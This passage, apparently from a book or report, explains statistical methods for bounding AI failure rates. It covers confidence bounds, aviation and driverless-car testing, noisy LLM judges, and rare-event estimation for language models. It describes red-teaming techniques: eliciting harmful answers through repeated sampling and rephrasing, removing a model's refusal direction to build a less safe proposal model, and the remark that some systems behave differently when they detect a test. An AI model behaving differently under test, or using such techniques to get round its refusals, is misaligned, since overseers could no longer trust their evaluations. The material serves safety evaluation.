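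The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that passes 10,000 trials may have a failure rate of zero, and the tests cannot distinguish this from a rate of 1 in 100,000. The derivation requires that the tester draw the trials at random from the requests that the promise covers (whether next month's requests will resemble them is a separate problem) and that something reliably recognise failures. The trials must also be independent, and ten thousand rewordings of twenty complaints are closer to twenty independent trials than to ten thousand.

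### When some tests fail

Most systems fail some of their tests. The standard method for this case dates from 1934 and bears the names of its inventors, Clopper and Pearson. If k of the n trials fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which a result as good as this one, meaning k failures or fewer, would have had a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

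Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. When k = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the same bound as the zero-failure case. The limits for 10,000 trials are as follows.

| Failures in 10,000 trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 |
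| 10 | 17.0 in 10,000 |

To get a lower limit as well, an analyst splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval. Ten failures in 10,000 trials then give an interval for the failure rate of 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000.

One failure does not necessarily rule out the shop's promise, since 947 trials with a single failure also support a rate of 1 in 200. But the supplier has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose it plans 598, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 947, hoping to see no more. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 200 has a 5% chance of passing the original test, and the option to extend raises this to about 7.6%. A supplier who can keep extending the test, or who starts again after a bad run without reporting it, can eventually get almost any system to pass.

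### What 95% confidence does not mean

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, explain in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the 95% applies to the test procedure, not to the particular bound it produces. Before the test, the bound is a random quantity, and the procedure has a 95% chance of producing a true one. After the test, the bound is a fixed number, and the agent's failure rate is either below it or not. The shop's result therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 200.

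A certificate based on a test procedure with 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being true. Suppose 1,000 suppliers all have agents with failure rates just above 1 in 200. Each supplier runs 598 tests, and about 50 of them see no failures, by luck. Those 50 then certify that their agents fail at most 1 time in 200. They can correctly report that they used a procedure with 95% confidence, but all of their certificates are false. To work out the probability that a particular certificate is true, a buyer would also have to know how common good agents were before testing.

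The confidence level is separate from the failure rate, so 95% confidence does not mean that the agent behaves well 95% of the time. A supplier can make the failure rate look better by lowering the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 10,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 0.7 failures in 10,000, less than a quarter of the bound that the same trials give at 95%.

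### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Showing by testing that a system meets this requirement, at 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

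In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the general case, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that nobody can show such rates by testing ordinary programs. An ordinary program does not wear out, and it gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. But its inputs come from the outside world more or less at random, so its failures also occur at random and can be analysed with the same statistics as light bulb failures. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A test that ran until the first failure would last 1,141,550 years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that such equipment is so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

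Engineers had proposed two ways around this. One was to test a program, repair each fault as it appeared, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to qualify, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so removing one helps little. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

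The other proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testing cannot show that the versions fail independently either, because joint failures may be rare enough to escape a century of testing and still be a thousand times more frequent than the calculation predicts. A shop that has three language models vote on each refund should expect the same problem, especially if the models learned from much the same text.

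The argument is sound, but it applies to guarantees stated in hours of operation, and some guarantees are not. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so a billion hours contain at least 36 trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. They thought this exception had little practical value, because slow systems usually do more work per input and someone has to check whether each answer is right.

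The refund agent comes closer to the exception than a flight computer does. A supplier can run thousands of test conversations at once, and at a cent each, 3 million of them would cost 30,000 dollars. But a person who spent one minute checking each conversation would need 50,000 hours. Testing could therefore support a promise of one failure in a million requests only if there were a cheaper way to judge the results than having a person do it.

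### Miles without a driver

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years.

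That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate equals the human one and we want to measure it to within 20%, we need to observe about 96 deaths, from (1.96 / 0.2)². This takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer fleet would take longer, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish that these cars were safe by test driving them before selling them to the public.

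Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the smaller distance. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it was adding about 50 million every quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million within about a week. The conclusion about testing before sale has still held up, because Waymo collected these miles while running a public taxi service.

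Waymo's record does, however, include a fatal crash. An Arizona news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. The death counts here because the human figure of 1.09 also includes deaths regardless of fault, though few people would blame the Waymo. If this were the only death to count, the required distance would rise from 275 million to about 435 million miles, which the fleet might reach in the spring of 2027. The fleet would need about another 43 years at the present rate to reach the 8.8 billion miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

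For less rare events, the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies 3 crashes, against a human benchmark of 58. Even the upper end of a 95% interval around 3 is about 9, less than a sixth of the benchmark. The main doubts are about the comparison, not the sample size. Waymo chose how to adjust the human benchmark to its own streets. Its software also changed over those miles, as the school-bus fix shows, so they are not strictly repeated trials of one system. An independent study by the American insurers' research institute, the IIHS, gives some reassurance. Clubic reports that it examined 50 million of the miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

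Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the larger RAND figures and argues that millions of miles, not billions, are usually enough to validate a target for fatal crashes. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. RAND's own figure for showing that the death rate is below a limit is 275 million miles, and its figures reach the billions when the aim is to measure the rate precisely. A stricter limit also requires more miles. In Sweden, human drivers cause so few fatal crashes that Young too requires 1.9 billion miles.

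### Evidence from before the test

A common objection to all these calculations is that they should take account of what is known about a system before it is tested. The supplier, for example, has reviewed the design and may have sold earlier versions for years. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this criticism of Kalra and Paddock. Its author, who had helped to reanalyse their problem, thinks it more realistic to ask how much the test driving adds to the claims a developer could already make.

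Bayesian statistics provides a way to do this. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two settings, a and b. Roughly speaking, the analyst reasons as if they had already seen a failures in b hours. After a further t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

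((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

They represent an analyst with no useful prior knowledge by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and an analyst who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Without prior evidence, the Bayesian approach requires no less testing than the classical one.

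Prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. We can apply the same formulas to the refund agent by counting requests instead of hours. If a = 1 and the earlier evidence is worth 400 clean requests, about 200 more clean requests are enough for a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. This is also a probability about the agent itself, which most buyers wrongly think a confidence level is.

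The conclusion can depend almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours, sees no failure, and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. They work out what the engineer must have believed before the test. In one example, the prior already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the test raised this to 50%. With other priors that lead to the same conclusion, the test raises the probability even less.

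A prior that strong needs its own evidence, and a good record with past products supplies little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the method still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing on the next product. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The problem is probably worse for learned systems, since retraining can change any number of parameters at once.

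The Bayesian method is still worth using for modest claims, because the supplier has to write down its prior, which others can then dispute. The shop can ask where the 400 requests came from. It might accept them if they came from the same agent at another shop with similar customers, but it should ask for the other 400 tests if they represent the supplier's faith in its engineers.

### Certificates for language models

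Researchers now apply the classical method to language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying tests. Each specification is probabilistic, such as "the probability that a response is safe, over this distribution of prompts, is at least 0.99". A Lumos program defines the distribution and draws independent prompts from it. The tester runs the model on each prompt, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable response.

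The main difficulty is defining a distribution over conversations, which have no fixed form. Lumos does this with graphs. To test whether a chatbot gives in to persistent harmful requests, each node is a harmful question, and a line joins two questions if their meanings are close. The program picks a random path and asks the questions along it in order, which produces a conversation that stays on topic. For driving, a program can describe a scene and pass the description to another tool that makes an image.

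Most of the published results certify failures. Qwen-VL, a model that takes both images and text, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in scenes that involved a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it, at 95% confidence. For the second result, Chaudhary and colleagues used a separate verification program to bound the probability of a leak across all the replies the model might give to each prompt, rather than sampling one reply per prompt, so only the choice of prompts was random. A failure rate as high as 24% can be detected within a few dozen trials, but showing that failures are rare takes as many tests here as it does anywhere else.

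Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed language models. They say that methods which analyse the parameters directly do not scale to such models and lose too much precision, and that outsiders cannot see the parameters of commercial models. They may be right about properties like politeness or the safety of advice, but their claim is too strong for the 100-dollar refund limit, which an action gate can enforce without statistics.

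A certificate also holds only for the distribution specified in the program. If the tester gives more weight to easy questions, the certified figure improves even though the model is the same. This limit also applies to distributions described as adversarial, because a program that draws attacks at random measures how often an average attack works, not how often the best one does. A buyer should therefore read the specification as carefully as the result. Lumos makes this easier because the specification is a short program rather than a set of tangled test scripts.

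### When the judge makes mistakes

The failure counts so far depend on somebody being able to recognise a failure. In large tests of language models, the judge is usually another language model. Automatic judges make mistakes, as Kadadekar found when he checked their verdicts by hand.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out what these mistakes do to the statistics. They describe a judge by two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags a response that really is a failure, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags an acceptable one. If the highest tolerable failure rate is α, a system exactly at this limit will have a share

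α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

of its responses flagged. The tester should compare the flagged share with α′ and not with α.

Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of wrong denials and also flags 2% of correct replies. For a failure limit of 0.5%, the corresponding limit on the flagged share, α′, is 2.44%. A manager who compared the flagged share directly with 0.5% would reject even a flawless agent, because the judge would flag 2% of its replies. A lenient judge causes the more dangerous error. If it never raises a false alarm but misses half the failures, an agent with 0.4% of its replies flagged appears to meet the limit while its true failure rate is 0.8%. With such a judge, the zero-failure bound after n trials without a flag also doubles, from 3/n to 6/n.

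In practice nobody knows the judge's two rates exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of responses that people have labelled, then run the judge on a much larger set. They lower the passing mark to allow for chance in both sets, so that the probability of certifying a system that exceeds the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The passing mark becomes

α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ),

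where n is the number of responses that the judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real failures and acceptable responses in the human-labelled set. The factor 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level.

If the staff calibrate the shop's judge on 100 wrong denials and 1,000 correct replies, and the judge then labels 10,000 replies, the passing mark drops from 2.44% to about 1.7%. The judge would flag about 2% of the replies even from an agent that almost never failed, so that agent would usually not pass. Nearly all of the correction comes from uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate, so labelling more replies with the same judge would hardly help. The staff would have to calibrate the judge on about 4,000 correct replies before a nearly perfect agent had even odds of passing. If they instead checked 598 of the agent's replies themselves and found no wrong denials, they could support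 the promise without a judge.

The method works better when the tolerable failure rate is high. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a limit of 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. They also derive when adding the judge's labels improves on using human labels alone. Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety agreed with the theory. All the practical methods they compared performed noticeably worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. They call this difference the oracle gap.

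This makes it harder to test for one failure in a million requests. The supplier can afford to run the 3 million conversations, but if its judge wrongly flags even one good reply in a thousand, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms along with the handful of real failures. People can review that many replies to remove the false alarms, but this won't find the failures that the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, somebody has to read a sample of the replies it passed.

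## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

At a failure rate of one per million uses, a million uses produce one failure on average. A failure is still not certain. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 = 63%.

If each use of a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million uses will produce one failure on average. About 37% of the time there will be no failures, but the average is still one because about a quarter of the time there will be two or more. The average number of failures is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sets the two equal in a footnote. The error is harmless at 1,000 uses, where both are about 0.001. At ten million uses the average is ten, which cannot be a probability.

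Large services therefore run into failures that their testers never saw. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. Ruling out a rate this low with the zero-failure bound would take about 300 million trials without a failure. The alternatives researchers have developed all try to get more information from each trial than whether it passed.

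### Extrapolating from near misses

Because a language model samples its replies, a question it refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Suppose the refund agent answers two requests correctly in a test, but would wrongly deny the first once in a million attempts and the second once in fifty. An ordinary test records two passes, while the elicitation probabilities show that the second request is 20,000 times as likely to be wrongly denied.

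What matters most in use is often the worst query, meaning the one with the highest elicitation probability among all n queries that the system will receive. The total can matter too. If p_i is the elicitation probability of query i, the probability that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n),

which is again 63% for 10,000 queries at 1 in 10,000 each, although none of them looks dangerous by itself.

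To forecast the worst query, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p in the test set into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They keep only the ten highest scores. In a test set of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest marks roughly the top 1 in 100. They fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these fractions and extend it to the top 1 in n.

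In a simplified case that uses only the two end points, the tenth highest elicitation probability might be 0.1% and the highest 1%. −log p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as queries become ten times rarer. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, to 3.1 and then 2.0. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

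The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns, and the line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution. But the theory does not establish that a language model's scores follow this pattern, or that the ten highest of 1,000 are extreme enough for it to apply, so the case for the method is mainly that it has worked.

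Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

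These results are good, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the experiments also forecast the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, because a single run of the model can compute it. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply with a telltale keyword, the average error was only a factor of 1.5, and when some query was going to exceed 50%, the forecast was correct about this three times out of four.

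### Why a forecast can be too low

Later work on other models has been less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They calculated the risk score by transforming the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

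The forecast errors come partly from noise, since the line is fitted to only a handful of scores. When the scores are plotted in the usual way, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why only a third of the forecasts for the Claude models were too low. Curvature also causes errors. If the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, extending the line gives too low a forecast.

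The most troubling error comes from a kind of input missing from the test set. Suppose one refund request in 20,000 concerns an order paid in two currencies, and the agent denies nearly all of these. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the ten highest scores will all belong to ordinary requests, and a line through them will contain no information about two-currency orders. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting method would not help, because the scores on common inputs may have little to do with the scores on rare ones.

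They propose instead training the model further to make its rare failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part, which stands in for the test set, and a large part, which stands in for actual use. They use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. They also block adjustments that would raise a risk score, to discourage the model from becoming predictable by behaving badly all the time. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply reduced the risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically cut it by a factor of 3.3 with one small model.

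This idea is promising for inputs that are too rare to appear in a small test set but appear in a large one. It probably helps little with inputs missing from both. Separately, none of these forecasts accounts for changes in what customers ask after the test.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Testers who have a model's parameters can make its failures common instead of waiting for them. Importance sampling, a long-established technique for rare events, draws replies from a second model, the proposal, that fails often. It then scales each failure down according to how much likelier the proposal was to produce it. If x₁ to x_k are replies from the proposal to a given prompt, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is

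(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where p(x_i) is the probability of that reply under the original model, q(x_i) is its probability under the proposal, and h(x_i) is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the refund agent answers a certain request with one particular wrongful denial once in 10,000 times, and the proposal gives the same denial half the time. Each denial from the proposal counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 out of 500 replies are denials, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. If the shop had drawn 500 replies from the agent itself, it would have seen no such denial 95% of the time.

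Angell and colleagues create the proposal by altering the original model while it runs. They average its internal activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, take the difference as the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove that direction. The altered model refuses less often. To keep it close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The refund example would need about ten thousand times fewer, but its proposal fails in exactly the same words as the agent. A real proposal mostly fails in words that the original would seldom use, and those samples contribute little to the estimate.

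The formula requires a proposal that can produce every reply the original can. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs, but a single run can still mislead. Suppose the refund agent has a second wrongful denial, which it gives once in 5,000 times and the proposal gives only once in 100,000. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, the second denial never appears, and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 3 in 10,000. In the other 0.5%, it appears, usually once, and the estimate jumps to about 4%. The average over many runs is still correct.

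Such an error is hard to catch by checking against direct samples. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm. In a related setting, where the input is random rather than the reply, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often turned up no triggering input and returned zero. A rival method, which works on internal activations, tended to overestimate. They argue that the choice should depend on which error would do more harm, so safety auditors may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. Their experiments used only very small models.

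### What repeated sampling has found

Angell and colleagues also show how much a test can miss by checking only one reply per question. They put 313 harmful questions to five models without special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always took the highest-scoring token. When they sampled 10,000 replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

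The 74.0% is the share of questions with at least one reply judged harmful, not the share of replies, so a question counts even if its other 9,999 replies were refusals. The figure also depends heavily on the judge, which was another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of the questions at least once, even for a perfectly safe model. The judge's error rate on Olmo's replies must have been lower than that, since Olmo's share was only 17.9%, but false alarms may account for some of the flagged questions.

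Small changes of wording had a large effect. Another model rephrased 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, with no attempt to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rephrasing raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. With 100 samples per question, Llama gave a harmful answer to 11% of the questions tested in their original wording and 61% in their worst rephrasing. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same question differently.

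The obvious remedy is to estimate the risk for many prompts and combine the results. This could also provide the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues mostly had to approximate with fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues tried a version of this, using 30% of their rephrased questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the questions at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting what strangers will ask.

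Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may also be dangerous, even during an evaluation. This is a minor concern for a chatbot whose replies only the testers read, but an agent that can make payments or run code would need a test environment isolated from real accounts and systems.

### Systems that outsiders can only query

Customers of a commercial model cannot modify its internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones, so it needs a graded measure of severity. The paper mainly uses reply length, because a rambling 20,000-token reply wastes the operator's money.

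Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, shows how the chain works. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies ran to at least 878 tokens. Starting from the prompts behind those replies, the program made small random changes and kept a changed prompt only if its reply still reached 878 tokens, until it had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of the new replies reached 1,719 tokens, and in the next round 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of the four fractions,

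0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 in 10,000.

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such reply, far too few for a good estimate. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 1.3%.

These probabilities apply to an artificial mix of prompts. Each prompt is a string of about 40 tokens, picked at random with the help of a small helper model, and few customers would type anything like it. When Eshra and colleagues changed the helper model, some estimates changed by as much as a factor of 100. One target model lapsed into endless repetition on 5% of prompts with one helper and on 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. They claim accuracy only in the range where they could compare the method with direct sampling, which it matched in the four cases they checked. The figures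 are more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts. A shop could apply the idea to its own customers' messages, but it would need a graded measure, other than length, of how close a reply comes to a wrongful denial.

### Lower bounds from a partial search

Anyone who runs a language model can read its probabilities directly as well as sample from them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents all possible replies to one prompt as a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds one token with the probability that the model assigns to it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Following every path and adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies would give the exact probability of harm, but the tree is far too large for this because the number of paths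 multiplies with every token.

A partial search of the tree of possible replies gives a lower bound on the failure rate. Suppose the refund agent begins a reply with "Sorry" 2% of the time, and after that word continues with a false statement of the returns policy 30% of the time. This path contributes 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. If a second path contributes 0.5%, the agent misstates the policy at least 1.1% of the time. Unexplored branches can only add to this figure, because no probability is negative, so the bound is sound and needs no confidence level.

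Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a harmful direction in the model's activations, much like the one Angell and colleagues use to make a model less safe. They first expand the branches that are both likely and close to this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still true.

The search stops at the first sign of harm and counts everything beyond that point as harmful. This is justified only if a harmful beginning can never turn into an acceptable reply. That is true for a list of banned words, because a word that has appeared stays in the reply, but not for many judgements about meaning. "We cannot refund you" is a wrongful denial if the reply ends there, but not if it continues "until the parcel reaches our warehouse, which should be tomorrow". Nazeri and colleagues used short word lists as judges in three of their four experiments,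 so the bounds in those three are sound for the appearance of the listed words, a rough stand-in for harm.

The lower bounds were very small. One experiment asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive, with a computing budget of 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the search proved that the probability of a listed word was at least 2 in 100 trillion. Ordinary sampling with the same budget, enough for only about a dozen replies, gave a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 26%, so the true probability could lie anywhere in a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. For a similar prompt to a small Llama model, the range was from about 4 in 10 million to 5%. More computing would narrow both ranges, but each would still apply only to one prompt with one set of sampling settings.

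Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is correct if "safe" means that harm never happens, and the search can refute such a promise with a single path. It can also refute a numerical promise, if the lower bound exceeds the promised rate. But no lower bound, however small, can show that a system is safe. A bound of 2 in 100 trillion may mean that harm is almost impossible, or that the search stopped before it reached the likely branches. To show safety we need an upper bound, which has to account for all the replies that nobody has examined. (Some methods can compute one without sampling, and they belong with mathematical proofs.)

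### Estimates, forecasts and guarantees

Suppose the supplier wants to tell the shop that its agent misstates the returns policy less than once in a million replies. Importance sampling and RareTrap could estimate the failure rate for a stated prompt or mix of prompts, but the estimate may be far off if the sampling missed an important kind of failure. Extrapolation could forecast failures among requests that nobody has tested yet, but the forecast also depends on the worst of those requests continuing the trend seen in the tests. Only the partial search would give a guarantee, but it would guarantee a minimum failure rate, which can't support a claim that failures are rarer than one in a million.

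None of these methods therefore justifies writing "less than once in a million" into a contract. The supplier would still need the 3 million failure-free trials and a reliable judge, or a different kind of argument.

The methods are more useful for deciding whether to release a system than for making promises about it. If they forecast that some query will soon break the agent, the supplier has a good reason to delay the launch, and loses only some time if the forecast is wrong. A forecast that the agent will not fail is much weaker evidence, because it would be the same if the tests had left out a kind of request that makes the agent fail.

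## The assumption that use will resemble testing

A test set can mislead if it leaves out a kind of request, or if customers ask for different things after the test. When the supplier of the refund agent promises at most 1 wrong denial in 200 "on requests like last month's", the promise applies only if future requests resemble last month's, which the test cannot check. Statisticians have found a weak form of this assumption that still supports a guarantee. Real deployments can break even the weak form, because the world changes, users adapt, developers release updates, and some systems behave differently when they detect a test.

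### Exchangeability

A sequence of cases is exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Suppose someone removes the dates from 99 of last month's refund requests and one of tomorrow's, then shuffles them. If the requests are exchangeable, nobody can do better than chance at picking out tomorrow's.

Independent draws from one fixed mix of requests are always exchangeable, but requests can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a clerk reads 100 requests in random order, and exactly 10 of them are fraudulent. Every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable. But if the first 60 requests include all ten frauds, the other 40 must be honest, so the requests are not independent. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker assumption than the independence required by the confidence bounds for repeated tests. It still rules out trends, such as fraud becoming more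 common during the year, because a late request would then be more likely to be fraudulent than an early one.

### A threshold from 99 cases

Conformal prediction assumes little beyond exchangeability. Suppose the refund agent must work out which clause of the shop's returns policy applies to a request, and it gives each clause a probability. A clause's score is one minus its probability, so a high score means a poor fit. The staff take 99 past requests, determine the right clause for each, and record that clause's score. They use the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For each new request, the agent lists every clause whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, it lists every clause with a probability of at least 15%.

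If the requests are exchangeable, the list contains the right clause with a probability of at least 90%. The score of the new request's right clause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, and ties can only raise the probability. With n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), with the place rounded up to a whole number.

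This argument holds even if the agent is poor. A poor agent gives the right clause a low probability, so the threshold rises and the lists get longer, perhaps until they contain the whole policy. The guarantee then still holds but is worthless, so a buyer should ask how long the lists are.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the staff might have used. If the requests are independent, the long-run rate varies between these sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 6 shops in 100 would have a rate below 85%. Using more calibration cases reduces this variation.

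They do not fix a more serious problem, which is that the guarantee holds on average but not necessarily for each group of customers. Suppose one request in ten is in Spanish. The list could contain the right clause for every English request and for no Spanish one, and the overall rate would still be 90%. This can easily happen because the threshold leaves out the tenth of cases with the highest scores, and if the agent reads Spanish badly, those will be mostly the Spanish ones.

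The shop can calibrate separately on 99 Spanish requests, which gives each language its own 90% guarantee. But it has to choose the groups in advance and find enough cases for each, and a smaller group within one of them may fare just as badly. Without further assumptions, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee 90% for every kind of request, however narrow, unless it makes the lists uselessly long.

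### Limiting a loss, and declining to answer

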